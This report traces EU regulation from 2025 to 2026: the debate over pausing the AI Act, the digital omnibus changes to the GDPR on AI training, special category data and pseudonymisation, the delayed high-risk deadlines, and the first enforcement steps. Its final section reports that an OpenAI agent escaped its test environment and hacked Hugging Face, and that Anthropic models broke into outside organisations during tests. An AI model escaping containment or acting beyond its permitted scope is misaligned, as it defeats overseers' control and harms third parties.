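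Smaller AI companies made this point too. Daudet, the head of the French company LightOn, told Sifted that nobody could know what compliance would involve in practice. Peter Sarlin of Finland's Silo AI wanted to suspend enforcement for around six months, a much shorter delay than the large companies were seeking. Some governments had not yet set up a lead authority to enforce the Act. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of the European Parliament Axel Voss, warned in spring 2025 that many member states lacked the money and the experts to enforce it.

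Zenner nevertheless opposed a pause. Voss and others had warned during the negotiations that the deadlines were too tight, he said, but regulators should now apply the law as well as they could. He feared a pause would make the EU look as if it gave up its plans at the first sign of opposition. He argued again for holding firm in *Don't abandon our values*, written with Sebastian Hallensleben of the AI company Resaro.

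Civil society groups worried more about the protections people would lose. On 9 July, 43 associations, including European Digital Rights and the consumer organisation BEUC, asked the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. They wrote that simplification should "build on hard-won legal protections, not dismantle them", as quoted in Newswav's *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory argued that a delay would reward companies that wanted less regulation altogether and could leave consumers exposed to harmful products. A two-year delay would mean two more years in which a flawed system could wrongly reject job applicants without being subject to the Act's requirements for testing and human oversight.

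Some people took a middle position. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, considered a delay acceptable but thought the law would lose momentum if the delay was long. Eduardo Ustaran, a privacy lawyer at Hogan Lovells, pointed out that regulators could be patient at first, as privacy authorities had been after the EU's Court of Justice struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. This needs no new law, but it gives companies less certainty than a new date. Virkkunen acknowledged that the debate itself was doing damage, because the uncertainty made companies less willing to engage with the process.

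The case for delay was much stronger for high-risk systems than for general-purpose models. Model developers received the Code and further Commission guidance in July, and had another year before they could face fines. Companies with high-risk systems were still waiting for standards, and enforcement was due to begin on the same day as their deadline.

In late September, one proposal would have delayed enforcement of the high-risk rules by up to a year, according to SGH Warsaw School of Economics (2025). Virkkunen had planned to decide on a pause by the end of August, but the Commission was still undecided as it prepared its October Apply AI Strategy, a plan to spread the use of AI in European industry. MLex's *EU keeps buying time on AI Act's potential pause* reported that the Commission would therefore not announce a pause alongside the strategy. The Commission proposed one in November.

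## The November 2025 leak and what became law in 2026

On 10 November 2025, nine days before the Commission was due to present its digital omnibus, O'Regan reported in Politico on leaked drafts of the part that would change the GDPR. The omnibus was a set of proposals to amend several digital laws at once. Its proposed GDPR changes went much further than the record-keeping change of that spring. Other outlets covered the story within hours, crediting Politico for the documents.

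### The leaked plans

SiliconANGLE's *EU set to relax data protection rules to boost AI growth* (2025) lists the main changes in the drafts:

- AI developers would get new exemptions to use special category data to train and run their systems.
- The Commission would revise the definition of special category data.
- Pseudonymised data, in which codes or similar substitutes hide people's identities, would not always count as personal data.
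- Websites and apps would get legal grounds other than consent for tracking users.

TechRadar's *Major privacy laws* (2025), which also drew on Politico's documents, reported that the changes could be "targeted" and technical and leave the GDPR's core principles alone. The Czech Republic, Estonia, France, Austria and Slovenia already opposed rewriting the GDPR, while Germany appeared to support it and Finland welcomed changes that would make European AI more competitive.

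The German news site Netzpolitik also published a leaked draft. Drawing on that text, DW's *EU plans to ease GDPR laws and AI constraints in major shift* (2025) explains that the new definition of special category data would still have covered a person's direct answer to a question about health or religion, but not information that a company inferred, for example from browsing habits. The draft would also have allowed companies to train AI on personal data "for purposes of a legitimate interest".

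### How the GDPR changes would work

The first change was an exception to the ban on using special category data, for developers that collect such data unintentionally. The law firm Kennedys sets out the conditions in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. Developers must use state-of-the-art measures to avoid collecting the data, and must find and remove any they still collect. If removal would take disproportionate effort, they may leave the data in but must stop the system from using it in its output or disclosing it to others.

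Under this exception, the man whose sister posted about his chemotherapy in 2016 would lose his strongest argument against X. X would have to try to filter the post out. If it failed, it could still keep the model, provided removing the post was too burdensome and the chatbot did not reveal his illness.

The exception has a practical justification, since a literal reading of today's law would rule out most training on web text. The American digital rights group EFF objects that nobody knows which measures will count as proportionate. It also points out that AI systems could handle sensitive data that other software, even if it posed equal or lower risks, could not.

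The second change, a new Article 88c, would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI models. A company would still have to pass the three-stage test, document the assessment and let people object. Laws that require consent in particular situations would still apply.

Article 88c would mostly turn the European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion into law. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) welcomes the AI provisions because they settle questions that the Board had deliberately left open. The legal scholars Felix Bieker and Katherine Nolan, writing in Verfassungsblog's *European AI FOMO* (2026), doubt that the current GDPR allows this kind of AI training at all, so for them the article would actually loosen the law. Noyb, the privacy group that fought Meta's training plans, calls it a "free pass". That is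 too strong, because a company could still fail the balancing test, but people who never hear about the training cannot object to it.

The change to the rules on pseudonymised data could have had the widest effect. Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes, keeps the key and sends the records to an AI company. Under the Commission's proposal, the records would remain personal data for the hospital, but not for the company if it had no realistic means of identifying the patients. The company could then train a model on them without a legal ground under the GDPR, and patients would have no right under that law to object to the company's use. The records would not become personal data for the company merely because it might later pass them to somebody who could identify the patients.

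The Commission based this change on a September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's authority for failing banks. Kennedys agrees that the proposal follows the Court's case law, but EFF says the Commission restated only part of the judgment and ignored other cases. EFF warns that a company could escape the GDPR by moving identifiers into a separate part of its business, even though people would be no harder to identify. The proposal would also have let the Commission set criteria for when pseudonymised data stop being personal data for certain organisations.

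### What changed before 19 November

The Commission presented the omnibus on 19 November, as planned. Most of the leaked changes were still in it:

| Subject | Leaked plans | Proposal of 19 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Special category data in AI training | New exemptions for AI developers | An exception for data the developer did not seek, with a duty to remove them where feasible |
| Definition of special category data | Narrower, with less protection for inferred information | No narrower definition |
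| Legitimate interest | A ground for training AI | The same, with a right to object and required safeguards |
| Pseudonymised data | Not always personal data | Not personal data for an organisation that cannot realistically identify the person |
| Cookies and tracking | Broader grounds beyond consent | Consent still the main rule, with one-click refusal and a way to set preferences in the browser |
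| High-risk rules in the AI Act | A delay of one year | A delay of up to 16 months |

The narrower definition of special category data would have had effects well beyond AI. An advertiser that inferred from a woman's shopping that she was pregnant might no longer have had to treat that as health data. Kennedys' account of the final proposal lists only two changes to Article 9: the exception for AI and another for biometric checks in which the user keeps sole control of the data.

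The leaked plan's cookie rules seemed to favour companies that track users, but the proposal would also help users by making websites wait six months before asking again for consent that a visitor had refused. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* confirms that consent would remain the main condition for accessing data on a person's device.

### The Commission's defence and the critics' case

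Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said before the launch that the aim was "not to lower the high privacy standards we have for our citizens". When Henna Virkkunen and Michael McGrath presented the package, each stressed three times that it did not compromise fundamental rights, according to Bieker and Nolan. McGrath also called the changes to the GDPR minimal. That is hard to accept for pseudonymised data, because the GDPR would no longer have covered some of this data when held by certain companies.

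The economic argument came largely from Mario Draghi. In September 2025, a year after his report on competitiveness, he called for a "radical simplification of the GDPR", especially for training AI models, and for a pause in applying the AI Act. CEPA, a Washington think tank, published a supportive analysis that describes the reform as an attempt to separate harmless uses of data from those that do real harm to privacy.

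Jan Philipp Albrecht, who helped write the GDPR as a member of the European Parliament, said the plans undermined European standards "dramatically". In an open letter, 127 civil society organisations warned of "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". EFF objected that the Commission was making structural changes with much less analysis than such a reform requires.

Critics also saw American influence. The Financial Times had reported that the Trump administration was pressing European officials to simplify their digital rules. Paula Pinho, the Commission's chief spokeswoman, answered that the work had begun before Trump took office. Draghi's 2024 report supports her on where the idea came from, but American pressure could still have affected the details later. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights*, produced by campaign groups,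 compared the proposals with the lobbying positions of large technology companies. This can show that the companies got what they asked for, but not that their lobbying was the reason.

### The GDPR changes in Council and Parliament

Member states moved to delete the new definition of personal data within about three months, although Kennedys had expected it to be among the changes most likely to survive. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reported that the Cypriot presidency, which chaired their talks in early 2026, left the definition out of a compromise text dated 20 February. Politico and Euractiv had both obtained the text, but IAPP does not name the Politico reporter. No known 2026 article on the omnibus carries O'Regan's byline.

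Europe's data protection authorities had criticised the definition a few weeks earlier. They wrote that it "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", and that the Commission should not decide when pseudonymised data fall outside the law. The compromise text also dropped that power. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network that had opposed reopening the GDPR in 2025, welcomed these deletions in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

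The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation. The European Data Protection Board would give technical and legal guidance. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) suspects that the definition is unchanged only on the surface, since the new rules on pseudonymisation are also meant to make AI training easier.

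Both AI-specific changes survived. The Brussels Times reported that companies could rely on legitimate interest for training, subject to a right to object, and that the exception for special category data remained, with more safeguards. The Council rejected the plan to let people set their cookie preferences once in the browser, the one part of the reform civil society groups had welcomed. It would instead exempt more cookies from consent, such as those that measure a site's audience.

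Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Austria and Estonia had opposed a rewrite from the start, but Germany had appeared to favour one in November 2025. According to Rudl's government sources, Germany objected partly because the Commission had not studied the likely effects first. Germany also wanted websites to be allowed to ask for cookie consent again after three months rather than four, so not all of its objections favoured privacy.

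Parliament does not yet have a position. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal, and members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy rules. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) scored the amendments by their effect on privacy and found that those from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group, would weaken privacy the most. The Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left had positive scores. noyb is a campaign group, so its scores are a better guide to the direction of each party's amendments than to their legal merit.

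Parliament was expected to settle its position in February 2027, after which talks with the Council could begin. A split inside the EPP has since made that date harder to meet. *Digital Omnibus*, published by Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament had paused its negotiations by early December 2026 because of the dispute.

### How the AI Act changes became law

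The Commission had put the AI Act amendments in a separate proposal, which moved much faster. Legislators had a deadline of 2 August 2026, when the rules for high-risk uses would otherwise start to apply.

The Commission's plan would have delayed the rules by up to 16 months, until the Commission confirmed that the necessary standards and tools were available, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026). Parliament wanted fixed dates instead and adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but if the standards are late again, companies will face a deadline without the standards they need to comply, as they did in 2025.

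Negotiators from Parliament and the Council failed to reach a deal on 28 April. They mostly agreed on the delay but disagreed on whether makers of machinery and medical devices should follow only their own sectors' safety laws, and not the AI Act too. The EPP and the German government wanted this change, while the centre-left and several member states opposed it. The German coalition was divided. A day before the talks, the Social Democrats in Germany's parliament had written to German MEPs urging them to resist the change.

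The negotiators reached an agreement on 7 May. According to Orrick, the compromise moved machinery to the part of the Act where fewer of its duties apply, and lets the Commission limit duties for other products if the sector's own law has equivalent requirements for AI. Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The amendments then appeared in the EU's Official Journal and were in force by 29 July, days before the old deadline.

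| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps and AI-made child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

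A high-risk system in the first row that goes on sale before 2 December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. Because of the delay, a company could launch software for ranking job applicants in November 2027 and sell it for years without the conformity assessment that a competitor launching a month later would need. Amnesty International criticised this kind of exemption during the negotiations. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not they are modified.

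The Commission's proposal did not include the ban on nudification apps. Parliament pushed for it after scandals during the negotiations, Roccia recalls in *A view from Brussels*. The ban covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It can also cover a general image generator that wasn't designed for this, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images because the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The ban could therefore matter for tools like Grok, whose sexualised images the DPC is investigating.

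The amendments also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. They also let more companies use special category data to detect and correct bias in their systems, if this is strictly necessary and they first consider using other data.

### Enforcement since August 2026

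The delay did not cover general-purpose models, so the Commission gained its enforcement powers over their providers on 2 August 2026, as planned. The Commission added 38 people to the AI Office and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026).

The powers arrived just after two serious incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests.

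Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August. On 11 September, Regnier told journalists that it was high time for providers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

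In October, Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the EU AI Office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The office sent the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Both companies received formal questions even though they had signed the Code of Practice in full.

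Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. One difficulty is that the Act regulates models placed on the EU market, while these models caused harm during testing. Jimmy Farrell of the policy group Pour Demain had argued for broader coverage that spring, when discussing Mythos, a model Anthropic had held back because of its hacking abilities. In his view, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute, the duty to manage systemic risks covers a model's whole life, including before release, if the company plans to offer it in the EU. On that reading, the AI Office could also ask how a company contains such a model during testing.
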